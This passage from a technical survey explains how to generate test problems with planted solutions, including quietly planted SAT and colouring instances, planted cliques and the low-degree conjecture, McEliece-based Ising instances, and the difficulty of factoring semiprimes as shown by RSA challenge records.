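A planted formula with balanced literals can still differ from an unplanted one in other ways. Krzakala and Zdeborová studied a stronger property, which they called quiet planting, in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009). Apart from the planted solution and those close to it, a quietly planted instance has the same properties as a typical random one.

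Krzakala and Zdeborová demonstrated this on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. The maker gives every point a random colour, then adds random links between points of different colours. All the colours play the same role, so the number of links at a point is unrelated to its colour. When they ran a local search program on planted and unplanted networks with 100,000 points and five colours, they could see no difference in its progress. This holds as long as unplanted networks can still be coloured. With more links, only the planted colouring and its close relatives remain. The best algorithms they tried could not find these efficiently until the average number of links per point reached 16. Above that, belief propagation finds the planted colouring unaided. With three colours, belief propagation already works at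 such a low number of links that planted networks are easy to colour at every density.

The clauses of random 3-SAT lack this symmetry between values, and Krzakala and Zdeborová said their results didn't apply to it. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2012) extended the method to 3-SAT, using the condition p1 + 2·p2 + 3·p3 = 3/2. Up to a certain number of clauses per variable, which depends on the shares p1, p2 and p3, formulas planted this way are statistically equivalent to random ones. The argument relies on the cavity method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. Krzakala and colleagues call their results "presumably-exact conjectures", though mathematicians have since confirmed many other predictions of the cavity method.

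A test-maker will often want more than 4.27 clauses per variable, so that the only solutions are the planted one and others close to it. Nearly all unplanted formulas above that ratio have no solution, so planted and unplanted formulas can't be equivalent. The important question is then whether a fast solver can find the planted solution.

### Where the hard formulas are

Belief propagation keeps an estimate of how likely each variable is to be true and repeatedly updates the estimates of variables that share clauses. In a balanced formula, an estimate of 50% for every variable is consistent with all the clauses but doesn't help find a solution. The solver makes progress only if small deviations from 50% grow.

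With α clauses per variable, each variable appears in 3α clauses on average and so shares clauses with 6α others. Each update multiplies a deviation by x as it passes it to a neighbouring variable, where x is the average product of two literals' values in a clause, counting true as +1 and false as −1. This average is −1/3 in a clause with one or two true literals and 1 in a clause with three. Under the balance condition, x is −2·p2/3. The deviations have random signs, so their squares add up, and one round of updates multiplies the average square by 6αx². The deviations shrink to zero if this factor is below 1 and grow in the direction of the planted solution if it is above 1. The threshold is α = 3/(8·p2²), which is the formula of Krzakala and colleagues for 3-SAT.

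| Planting in 3-SAT | p1 | p2 | p3 | Clauses per variable at which the deviations start to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assignment and its opposite | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Geometric weights | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 2.99 |
| Close to parity | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 37.5 |
| Parity | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | Never, but Gaussian elimination works |

Formulas are hard to solve when they have too many clauses for ordinary solutions to exist and too few for the deviations to grow. 3-SAT has such a hard region only when p2 is below about 0.30. With p2 = 0.1, the region runs from 4.27 to 37.5 clauses per variable. Below 4.27, a solver can also look for the solutions a random formula would have anyway, which is as hard as solving an unplanted formula.

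The geometric weights in the table show how tests on particular solvers can mislead. Moore, Jia and Doug Strain studied this kind of planting in 2005. Each additional true literal multiplies a clause's weight by a constant, which must be about 0.618 for balance. They found a region where all three solvers they tested failed or took exponential time. But Krzakala and colleagues argue that these 3-SAT formulas are easy at every density. Above 2.99 clauses per variable, belief propagation moves toward the planted solution. Below that density, the formula has so few clauses that simulated annealing, a form of local search that accepts fewer and fewer bad moves over time, finds a solution in linear time.

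The same weighting works for longer clauses. Krzakala and colleagues calculate a hard region from 9.93 to 10.91 clauses per variable for clauses of four literals, from 21.1 to 35.4 for five, and from 43.4 to 111 for six. They describe their hard 3-SAT formulas, along with a similar set that Harri Haanpää and colleagues published in 2006, as the hardest known with a guaranteed solution. Their argument covers local search and belief propagation but not every possible algorithm, and Gaussian elimination is an obvious exception.

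A formula close to parity can lie well inside the calculated hard region and still be easy because it is small. With p2 = 0.1, a solver can still turn every clause into an equation, but a tenth of the equations are wrong. Gaussian elimination adds equations together, so the errors accumulate, and the sum of ten equations is correct only about 55% of the time. The solver can instead pick just enough independent equations to determine all the variables, solve them, and test the result on the formula. With 100 variables, all the chosen equations are correct about once in 38,000 attempts, which a computer can make within minutes. With 1,000 variables, this happens about once in 10^46 attempts. Mandrà, Munoz-Bauza and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols*, make the related objection that quiet planting in general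 is less useful for small and medium-sized tests, because its properties hold for typical instances as the number of variables goes to infinity.

### A scale of quietness

A planting can leak information about its solution through pairs of literals but not single literals, or through triples but not pairs. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, measure this with a test that counts each true literal as +1 and each false one as −1, multiplies the values in a group of literals, and averages the product over all clauses the generator might produce. The distribution complexity r is the size of the smallest group with a nonzero average. Naive planting has r = 1, balanced 3-SAT has r = 2 if p2 is above zero, and parity clauses have r = 3.

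For r of at least 2, the best known efficient algorithms need roughly n^(r/2) clauses, ignoring logarithmic factors, to recover the secret assignment to n variables, apart from special cases like parity. When r is 2, this is n clauses, which fits the result that belief propagation starts to work at a fixed number of clauses per variable. When r is 3 or more, the number of clauses needed per variable grows with n. The secret assignment becomes the only solution at around n log n clauses, so between n log n and n^(r/2) clauses, the formula determines the solution but no known efficient algorithm can find it.

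In 3-SAT, only parity clauses reach r = 3 while keeping the formula satisfiable, and they are easy to solve. With four literals per clause, other kinds of clauses can reach it too. Feldman and colleagues give an example in which the planted solution makes one literal true in 3/8 of the clauses, two in 3/8, three in 1/8 and four in 1/8. The average is two out of four, so single literals reveal nothing about the solution. Pairs also reveal nothing, because they are equally likely to match (both true or both false) or differ. Clauses with one or three true literals contain equal numbers of matching and differing pairs, and the surplus of matching pairs in clauses with four true literals exactly cancels the shortage in clauses with two. Groups of three do reveal information, because they contain an odd number of true literals 5/8 of the time rather than half.

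So r is 3, and the known methods need about n^(3/2) clauses. For 10,000 variables that is a million clauses, or 100 per variable, ignoring constants and logarithms. About 100,000 clauses would already single out the planted solution. Plain Gaussian elimination doesn't work, since all 15 permitted patterns of true and false literals occur and no parity equation holds for every clause. With longer clauses of k literals, a maker can raise r to k − 1 in the same way.

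Feldman and colleagues also proved a lower bound that needs no unproved assumption. It applies to statistical algorithms, which get information about the formula only by evaluating functions on random clauses or by requesting averages, with about the error that a limited sample would have. Most versions of local search, convex optimization and methods based on eigenvectors can work this way. Such algorithms need about n^(r/2) clauses even to tell a planted distribution from random clauses when each evaluation returns one of at most n^(r/2) values, and about n^r when it returns only yes or no.

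Gaussian elimination is not a statistical algorithm, and it is hard to say precisely which other methods resemble it. In an earlier version of their paper, Feldman and colleagues conjectured that their limits held for all algorithms once they had excluded distributions with a simple algebraic form. Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett disproved this with an algorithm that fixes some of the variables and then uses Gaussian elimination. The revised conjecture covers only generators that mix in a constant share of completely random clauses, because algebraic methods fail when there are errors. The secret assignment violates a random four-literal clause one time in 16, so if a tenth of the clauses are random, it violates about 0.6% of the whole formula. The test-maker then knows an assignment that satisfies nearly every clause, but can no longer guarantee that any assignment satisfies them all.

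### Several solutions at once

Ahmadi and colleagues extended quiet planting to more than two solutions and let the maker choose how the solutions differ. The usual generator can't do this because it chooses the pattern of negations without considering which variables are in the clause. If a clause has only one true literal under the first solution, a second solution that differs on that variable and agrees on the other two violates the clause. A generator that ignores the variables will eventually produce such clauses. The opposite assignment avoids this problem only because it differs from the first solution on every variable.

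Their generator uses the variables in a clause to choose whether certain groups of literals will have an odd or even number of negations. For example, it can plant three solutions using clauses of six literals, with literals 1 to 4 in one group and 3 to 6 in another. For any given solution, one of the two choices makes an odd number of the group's literals true, and therefore at least one. One choice for the first group must suit at least two of the three solutions. The generator uses that choice, then sets the second group to suit the remaining solution. The negations are otherwise random.

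The two parity rules also fix the parity of literals 1, 2, 5 and 6 together, but they constrain no group smaller than four. Any three literals look like coin tosses, so r is 4. Statistical algorithms therefore need about n² clauses to detect the planting. The groups correspond to a linear code, which engineers use to correct errors in data. In general, a code with t independent groups allows up to 2^t − 1 solutions, and its smallest constrained group determines r.

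Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on Gaussian elimination can solve these formulas too, and they suggest adding a little noise. A programme of the US defence research agency DARPA has used their generator to test solvers inspired by quantum computing. Ahmadi and colleagues rate the resulting formulas among the most challenging made for the programme.

### Planted instances for optimisers

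Physicists usually write these problems as Ising instances, like the spin glasses of Hamze and colleagues, where the goal is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. A parity condition translates directly into an energy term that is higher when an arrangement violates the condition.

Tests of quantum optimisers especially need planted solutions. The quantum adiabatic algorithm starts with a system in the lowest-energy state of a simple problem and slowly changes the problem into the one to be solved. If the change is slow enough, the system ends in the lowest-energy state of the new problem. Most studies of the algorithm use instances with exactly one solution, according to *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (Bapst, Foini and colleagues, 2012).

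Generating such instances used to take exponential time. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2009), in *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, describe a fast way to make them. They use constraints such as "exactly one of these three variables is true", where changing any single variable breaks a satisfied constraint. If every variable belongs to at least two constraints, the solutions lie far apart. Above the satisfiability threshold, a planted instance very probably has one solution, or two where the problem has a symmetry. Part of this range is hard for local search and belief propagation. Zdeborová and Krzakala warn that these instances may be easier than ordinary satisfiability problems for exhaustive search programs, because setting one variable forces the values of others.

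Another method, Wishart planting, starts from a table of numbers W chosen so that multiplying it by the secret arrangement gives zero. The energy of an arrangement is half the squared length of its product with W. This is never negative, and it is zero for the secret arrangement, which therefore has the lowest energy. Mandrà and colleagues note that these instances can be hard even with few sites. But their difficulty depends on how many digits the numbers in W have, which is a problem for devices with limited precision. The maker also can't know in advance how many solutions there are.

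Mandrà and colleagues built their instances from the McEliece cryptosystem, which had by then resisted attack for 45 years. The public key is a table that turns a message of k bits into a longer string of N bits, each recording the parity of some of the message bits. The sender then flips t of the N bits. The owner of the private key knows the code's structure and can use it to correct the errors. Anyone else has N parity equations in k unknowns and knows that t of them are wrong, but not which. In the Ising version, the k message bits become the sites and the N equations become the energy terms. The secret message violates exactly t terms, and the code guarantees that every other message violates more.

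Mandrà and colleagues compared two solvers on these instances. Parallel tempering is a local search that runs many copies at different temperatures and swaps them. Stern's algorithm, a standard attack on the cryptosystem, refines the method of picking k equations and hoping that nearly all are correct.

| | Parallel tempering | Stern's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Message length k | 16 to 28 bits | 40 to 404 bits |
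| Errors t | 3 to 5 | 12 to 24 |
| Instances for each setting | 64 | 32 |
| Measured growth of the solving time | 2^k | 2^(0.061N) at the hardest settings |

Parallel tempering scaled no better than trying every message. Stern's algorithm was already about 100 times faster on 16-bit messages, and its measured running time grew at close to the theoretical worst-case rate of 2^(0.056N). Anyone who calibrated the instances with parallel tempering alone would have greatly overestimated their difficulty.

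Because the theory predicted the running times of Stern's algorithm well, Mandrà and colleagues could extrapolate to sizes they hadn't run. Their program would need about 55 core-years to solve an instance expected to take 2^64 elementary operations. The smallest version of the cryptosystem proposed for actual use has N = 3,488 and t = 64. Stern's algorithm would need more than 10^22 years to break it on Frontier, an American supercomputer that can perform over 10^18 operations per second.

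Much of the special hardware built for Ising problems accepts only terms that link two or three sites, but a McEliece term can link many. Adding sites can split long terms into shorter ones, though a version with only pairwise links may need up to k(N − k + 1) sites. For the smallest proposed key, where k is 2,720, that is about 2.1 million sites.

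## When can a clique planted in a random graph be found?

A clique is a set of points that are all linked to one another. To plant one, the maker starts with n points, tosses a coin for each pair, and links the pair on heads. The maker then picks k of the points at random and adds any missing links among them. The solver gets the resulting network, or graph, and the task is either to name the k points (recovery) or just to decide whether a clique was planted (detection).

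Information about a planted clique is spread more thinly across the graph than information about a solution is across a logic formula. In a 3-SAT formula with few clauses per variable, the value of one variable reveals a lot about nearby variables and almost nothing about distant ones. In a graph, learning that one point is outside the clique slightly changes the odds that each other point is inside it, as Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*.

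Random graphs also contain cliques by chance, and the largest has about 2·log2(n) points. For n = 10,000 this gives 27, a slight overestimate. A random graph of this size has on average about 12 cliques of 21 points, but only 0.0025 cliques of 22 points. A planted clique of 30 points is therefore larger than any likely to occur by chance, and a solver with unlimited time would find it. The fast methods work only when the planted clique's size, k, is at least some constant times √n, and √n is 100 here. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for cliques that grow more slowly than √n.

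### From counting links to searching subsets

The simplest method is to rank the points by their number of links. With 10,000 points, each point has about 5,000 links, give or take 50, and belonging to the clique adds about k/2. Luděk Kučera observed in 1995 that the clique's members have the most links once k exceeds a constant times √(n log n). In a graph of 10,000 points, the best-connected outsider has about 5,190 links, and the least-connected member has about 150 fewer than the members' average, so the ranking separates the two groups only once k reaches about 700. With k = 100, membership adds only about 50 links, which is too few for the ranking to separate members from outsiders.

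Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov did better in 1998 by using all the links together. Suppose a solver gives every point a random score, then repeatedly replaces each score with the sum of the scores of the points linked to it minus the sum of the others, rescaling the scores each time. Clique members keep adding to one another's scores, so the members of a large enough clique end up with the highest scores. The final scores form the leading eigenvector of a table with +1 for each link and −1 for each missing link, and the factor by which they grow in each round before rescaling is its largest eigenvalue. Without a planted clique, this eigenvalue is about 2√n, or 200. With a planted clique of more than √n points, it is about k + n/k, which is 217 for k = 150. Alon and colleagues used a table of ones and zeros, in which the second eigenvector reveals the clique, and proved that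 their method recovers cliques of at least 10√n points.

They also showed how to find smaller cliques by starting from a few guessed members. If k = 50 in a graph of 10,000 points, about one pair of points in 41,000 lies inside the clique. Such a pair has about 2,500 common neighbours, which include the other 48 members. Since 48 is close to the square root of 2,500, a good fast method should find them. Testing 41,000 pairs would take an ordinary computer a few hours. Each further guessed point halves the graph again but multiplies the number of tries by roughly √n. Guessing a fixed number of points therefore lowers the required clique size by a constant factor while the running time stays polynomial.

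*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) compares these methods and adds faster ones that count small patterns of links.

| Method | Clique size needed | For n = 10,000 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting links | A constant times √(n log n) | About 700 | n² |
| Second eigenvector | 10√n | 1,000 | n³ |
| Message passing (Deshpande and Montanari) | 0.61√n | 61 | n² log n |
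| Counting patterns (Kunisky and Mao) | 0.33√n | 33 | n^2.37 |
| Counting patterns, with guessed members (Kunisky and Mao) | 0.21√n | 21 | n^2.79 |
| Searching small subsets | Just over 2·log2(n) | 27 | n^O(log n) |

Most of these guarantees hold only as n grows without limit. At n = 10,000, a planted clique of 21 points is no larger than the natural ones, so no method could identify it. The exponents 2.37 and 2.79 also depend on matrix multiplication methods that are too slow at practical sizes.

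The last method works throughout the gap. The solver checks every set of about 2·log2(n) points, keeps those that form cliques, and for each one collects the points linked to the whole set. One of these sets lies inside the planted clique, and its common neighbours complete the clique. There are roughly n^(2·log2(n)) sets to try, which is more than any polynomial but far less than an exponential, so planted clique is never exponentially hard, whatever k the maker chooses. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, call this the fastest known algorithm for cliques of n^(1/2−δ) points, for any fixed δ above zero.

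### Evidence that the gap is real

Barak and colleagues doubt that anyone can derive the hardness of planted clique from P ≠ NP, because planted clique is an average-case problem. Researchers have instead proved that particular classes of algorithm fail when the clique is smaller than √n. These proofs need no unproved assumption, but each applies only to the class of algorithm it considers.

Mark Jerrum gave the first such proof in 1992. He studied a Markov chain, a random process that adds or removes one point of a clique at a time, favoring larger cliques. He showed that it can't efficiently find planted cliques much smaller than √n. This is weak evidence about the gap because, as Kunisky and Mao note, the same process also fails on cliques of about √n points, which other methods find easily.

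Feldman and colleagues studied statistical algorithms, which learn about an instance only through approximate averages, as in the results on planted formulas. They used a version of the problem with two groups of points and links only between the groups. Each point in the first group supplies a row of n random bits, one for each point in the second. In a fraction k/n of the rows, the bits at the same k secret positions are all ones. With n = 10,000 and k = 50, this raises the average at a secret position from 50% to 50.25%, while chance alone moves an average over 10,000 rows by about 0.5 percentage points. Seven secret positions together give a much clearer signal, since all seven are ones in about 1.3% of rows instead of 0.8%, but a random choice of seven positions contains only secret ones about once in 2 × 10^16 tries. Feldman and colleagues proved that every statistical algorithm faces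 a version of this tradeoff between weak signals and sets that are hard to find. Any such algorithm needs n^Ω(log n) queries when k is below n^(1/2−δ), which roughly matches the search over subsets.

Barak and colleagues studied the sum-of-squares method, a powerful family of convex optimisation programs. Such a program assigns something like a probability to each small group of points being in the clique. The assignment must obey consistency rules, such as that two unlinked points can't both belong and that the expected number of members must be k. If no assignment obeys the rules, this proves that the graph has no clique of size k. Barak and colleagues showed that random graphs usually do allow a consistent assignment for k close to √n, although their largest real cliques have only about 2·log2(n) points. The program therefore can't distinguish such a graph from one with a planted clique.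 The theorem covers versions that take time n^O(d) and cliques up to n^(1/2−c√(d/log n)), for some constant c. Kunisky and Mao point out that this doesn't quite reach every size below √n.

The low-degree method is the easiest of these to apply to new problems. It asks whether a polynomial of limited degree in the links has a clearly different average on planted and unplanted graphs, measured against its normal spread. If a link counts as +1 and a missing link as −1, the sum over all pairs is a polynomial of degree 1. With n = 10,000, a clique of 100 points raises this sum by 4,950, or 0.7 of its standard deviation of 7,071. A polynomial of degree 3 multiplies the three values in each triangle and adds up the products, and the clique shifts it by 0.4 standard deviations. In general, a pattern in which v points are all connected to one another gives a shift of about

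(k/√n)^v / √(v!).

When k is below √n, each point added to a pattern weakens its signal, but a solver can combine many different patterns. The number of tree-shaped patterns grows fast enough to offset this loss when k exceeds √n/√e, or about 0.61√n, the same threshold as for message passing. If k is n^(1/2−δ), each added point shrinks the signal by a factor of n^δ, and the solver needs patterns with on the order of log n points, which again leads to quasi-polynomial time.

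*Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* reports proofs that low-degree polynomials fail at both detection and recovery in this range. Wein's *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) notes that this result matches the conjectured threshold. Many other planted problems need polynomials of degree n^Ω(1) in their hard range, so planted clique is one of the easier ones by this measure.

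### Problems that broke the pattern

Planted parity equations were the standard exception, because Gaussian elimination solves them even though statistical, sum-of-squares and low-degree methods all fail. For years no other kind of exception was known, which made it easy to treat linear equations as a curiosity.

*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes another problem where a fast algorithm does better than low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds suggested was possible. Each sample is a point in d-dimensional space, random in every direction except a secret one, along which its coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. The best previous algorithm needed about d² samples, and the bounds suggested that no fast algorithm could use fewer. The new algorithm needs only d + 1, so for d = 100 it uses 101 samples instead of about 10,000.

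The method uses the fact that any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, which a solver can compute. The hidden signs must satisfy a linear equation with the same coefficients. Its unknowns are all +1 or −1, and lattice reduction, a technique for finding short vectors in a grid, recovers them. This works because the equation holds exactly, and a small amount of noise in the secret direction would make it fail, just as wrong equations make Gaussian elimination fail.

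Samuel Hopkins had already tried to exclude such cases when he stated the low-degree conjecture in 2018. In its version for graphs, the maker's procedure must treat all points alike, the unplanted graph must be completely random, and the maker must replace a fixed share of the links with fresh coin tosses. He conjectured that if low-degree polynomials can't detect the planting before the maker adds this noise, no fast algorithm can detect it afterwards. Under a more general form of the conjecture, failure up to degree D rules out running times much below n^D.

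Both forms of the conjecture are now known to be false. In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) hid values of secret polynomials in the links of a graph. Any set of up to nearly n links looks exactly like coin tosses, so under the conjecture, detecting the planting should take close to exponential time. But an algorithm detects it in time n^O(log n) by guessing the positions of about log n special rows and then correcting the errors.

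That left open whether the conjecture held for polynomial-time algorithms. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) showed that it does not, by giving a counterexample that can be detected in n² steps. Mao assigns each point a secret string of bits and computes every link from the strings at its two ends. The strings are independent enough that small sets of links look like coin tosses. To detect the planting, the solver takes about √n points, lists each one's links to a few fixed points, and extends each list with products of its entries. The extended lists are linearly independent in a random graph but dependent in a planted one, even if the planted graph has a little noise. Mao reached the construction through several rounds of discussion with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and checked the proofs himself.

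### How far the counterexamples reach

Researchers who use the low-degree method mostly answer that the counterexamples show where it applies. Holmgren and Wein took this view in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (2020). They refuted Hopkins's original wording of the conjecture by exploiting its definition of noise, then suggested changing that definition. Buhai and colleagues still accept low-degree failure as evidence of hardness, but want that evidence handled more carefully. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can detect through noise, though nobody has found a natural condition that does this.

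Chen and Li (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, list more than a dozen kinds of problem, including planted clique, where the low-degree method's predictions match the best known algorithms. They also prove a limited version of the conjecture. For certain tree-like patterns planted in graphs with few links, if low-degree polynomials fail to detect the pattern, no test of any kind can detect it after noise is added. The theorem is far from covering a clique in a dense random graph.

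The appeal to noise is less help for planted clique than it first appears because, as Zadik and colleagues point out, the problem is itself noiseless. A clique of 50 points has 1,225 links, and replacing 1% of them with coin tosses would remove about six, leaving a dense patch instead of a clique. So even if Hopkins's conjecture had been true, it would have supported only the claim that dense patches are hard to find.

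None of the counterexamples gives a faster way to find a clique. They depend on exact equations or algebraic codes, and nobody has found anything comparable in a planted clique. The main evidence for the gap is still that people have looked for a better algorithm since the 1990s without finding one. The same kind of evidence supported the exponential time hypothesis. Researchers still build on the gap. *Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation* (2026) assumes that planted clique is hard, and *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) uses a conjecture to turn its low-degree bounds for several planted cliques into claims about computation.

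### Cryptography from planted graphs

Ari Juels and Marcus Peinado proposed a one-way function based on hidden cliques in 2000. They made the planted clique smaller than the largest natural ones, so that it hardly changes the graph's statistics. A random graph with 10,000 points has about 26,000 cliques of 20 points, so one more is very hard to notice. The maker knows the planted clique, but a solver may submit any clique of the same size. In a graph of n points, a simple greedy search usually finds a clique of only about log2(n) points, which is 13 here. Juels and Peinado showed that finding a large clique in the planted graph stays hard if it is hard in an ordinary random graph.

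In 2010 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson based a public-key encryption scheme partly on the assumed difficulty of a related problem, finding an unusually dense patch in a graph with two groups of points. Buhai and colleagues cite three later works on cryptographic protocols that use the low-degree conjecture in their security analyses.

Planted cliques make inefficient secrets, however, because the time needed to search over subsets grows only quasi-polynomially with the size of the graph. A program can speed up the search by extending only sets that already form cliques. A random graph with 10,000 points has about 2 × 10^20 cliques of all sizes, so visiting them all takes about as many steps as trying every 68-bit key. The graph takes up six megabytes, compared with nine bytes for the key. A random graph with a million points has about 10^47 cliques but takes up more than 60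 gigabytes.

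## How good a ladder of difficulty do products of two primes make?

Products of two primes, or semiprimes, let a test-maker set difficulty in fine steps, and cryptographers have measured how much computation factoring takes at many levels of difficulty. But a solver with more computing power can factor larger semiprimes without having any more skill.

To make a semiprime of 1,024 bits, a program draws random odd numbers of 512 bits until two of them pass a primality test, then multiplies them. About one odd number in 177 at this length is prime, so a laptop needs only a fraction of a second. If both primes start with the binary digits 11, their product has exactly 1,024 bits. The maker can choose any length, and near 830 bits each extra bit adds only about 3% to the work of factoring the number by the best known method.

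The length of the product controls its difficulty reliably only if the primes are random and about equally long. The elliptic curve method's running time, for example, depends mainly on the length of the smallest factor, and LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists a 79-digit factor that Sam Wagstaff found with it in 2012. Numbers with a special algebraic form are also easier to factor. According to LORIA, the volunteer project NFS@home factored the 320-digit number 2^1061 − 1 in August 2012, more than seven years before anyone factored a 250-digit number from the RSA challenges. Random primes of equal length avoid both problems, but some faulty generators have produced primes that were far from random.

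Anyone with a desktop computer can factor the smallest of these products. Stamm-Wilbrandt timed a free factoring program on one desktop processor. The program took a second for a 59-digit number, 70 seconds for 79 digits, about an hour and a half for 100 digits and nearly 14 hours for 110.

### How the number field sieve works

The best known method for factoring large semiprimes is the number field sieve. *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2021) describes it along with an older method, the quadratic sieve. Both methods look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of N, the number to factor.

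The number 1,649 can be factored using the squares of 41 and 43. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². So (41 × 43)² − 80² is a multiple of 1,649. It also equals (1,763 − 80) × (1,763 + 80), or 1,683 × 1,843. Euclid's algorithm, a fast way to find the largest common divisor of two numbers, gives 17 for 1,683 and 1,649, so 1,649 = 17 × 97.

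The remainders 32 and 200 were useful because their only prime factors are the small primes 2 and 5, and each occurs an even number of times in their product. For a 250-digit N, the quadratic sieve needs remainders of about 125 digits that factor entirely into fairly small primes, and such remainders are extremely rare. The number field sieve, which has four steps, instead tests pairs of considerably shorter numbers.

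The first is polynomial selection, in which the solver chooses a whole number m and a polynomial f for which f(m) is N or a multiple of N. A simple way is to write N in base m and use the digits as coefficients. In base 11, 1,649 is 1·11³ + 2·11² + 6·11 + 10, so f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10. Some polynomials more often yield numbers that factor into small primes, so the solver tries a great many before settling on one.

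The next step is relation collection, or sieving. For pairs of small whole numbers a and b, the solver computes a − bm and b^d · f(a/b), where d is the degree of f. It keeps a pair, called a relation, if both results factor into primes below a chosen limit. Machines can test different pairs independently, so a solver can finish this step sooner by using more machines. Time-lock puzzles are meant to prevent this kind of speedup.

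In the linear algebra step, the solver looks for a set of relations in which every prime occurs an even number of times. This means solving an enormous system of odd-or-even equations, like those used to break parity clauses. The machines have to keep exchanging results, so this step is harder to divide among them.

Finally, the solver multiplies the chosen relations, which gives one square in ordinary numbers and another in a number field, an enlarged number system that contains a root of f. The solver takes both square roots and translates the second back into ordinary numbers, which gives two numbers whose squares differ by a multiple of N. Euclid's algorithm then finds a factor at least half the time. If it fails, the solver tries another set of relations. The solver doesn't know any digits of either factor until this last step, so a test can't give partial credit for a run that stops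 early.

The usual estimate of the running time is

L(N) = exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The exponent grows roughly with the cube root of the length, so the time is subexponential. Near 830 bits, another 24 bits double the work, while near 2,048 bits it takes another 41. The estimate depends on unproved assumptions about how often numbers break up into small primes. It also omits lower-order terms, which makes it more reliable for comparing two nearby lengths than for predicting the work at any one length.

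### From RSA-250 to RSA-896

The RSA challenge numbers let us compare the formula with actual computations. Their names are confusing because the number in the name may count decimal digits or bits, as Cook points out in *New RSA number factored*. RSA-260 has 260 digits, while RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 digits.

A French and American team factored RSA-250 in February 2020. The work took a few months on tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge*. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) quotes the team's figures of 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 for linear algebra. The same team had factored RSA-240 in December 2019, using about 1,000 core-years.

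The record then stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could confirm the claim with one division, but outsiders did not know how he had found the factor. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had apparently used no AI and suggested that he had tried primes at random, a method that could never have worked on a number this large.

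Lu published his method on 9 September. According to Root.cz (2026), he ran the number field sieve with a heavily optimized version of CADO-NFS, the free program behind the 2020 record. Cognition's AI programming agent, Devin, helped write and speed up code for graphics processors (GPUs), tune the settings and organize the runs. Sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the linear algebra used a table of about 656 million rows. Polynomial selection took 643 GPU-days, sieving 3,813 and linear algebra 467. The main computation took roughly two weeks, and Lu put the cost at about $414,000.

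On 19 September, Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896. He gives both factors on his page *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) and says he found them "with Claude". Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports his longer account, in which Claude helped adapt CADO-NFS to run on GPUs. The computation took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs and used about 30 GPU-years. An anonymous tracking site, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), also credits Lu with the November factoring of RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896.

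| Number | Bits | Work by the formula (RSA-250 = 1) | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 | 0.37 | About 1,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 1 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 2.6 | About 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 7 | About 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | 200 | Not factored |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | 2 × 10^11 | Not factored |

The formula fits these results well. It implies that RSA-250 should take 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240, which matches the team's figures. Emmanuel Thomé, of the team, told Scientific American that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much work as RSA-250. Factoring RSA-896 took about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as factoring RSA-260. The formula gives 2.6, but Lu and Weis had different code and possibly different GPUs.

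By the same formula, RSA-1024 would need about 900 GPU-years with Weis's setup, which would cost around $28 million at Lu's price per GPU-day. RSA-2048 would need about 10^12 GPU-years, though the formula is much less reliable when extrapolated that far.

### Insight, engineering and money

A solver can reach a higher rung with a better algorithm, better engineering or more computers. In 1999 a team factored the 512-bit RSA-155 with the number field sieve. The quadratic sieve, an older and weaker algorithm, needed another 27 years of hardware improvements to factor the same number. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* used it to do so in July 2026, on GPUs with more than a million small cores in total.

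More recent gains have come from refining the number field sieve. RSA-240 took much less computing than people expected from earlier records and the usual growth in computer power, which *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* attributes to algorithmic advances. Lu estimates that his sieving needs about a tenth of the computing required by the best publicly known methods, according to Root.cz, but he says he found no new mathematical attack. Weis likewise reported no significant speed-up of the algorithm itself. These two records are good evidence that AI systems can help with demanding software engineering, but not that they have discovered anything new about factoring.

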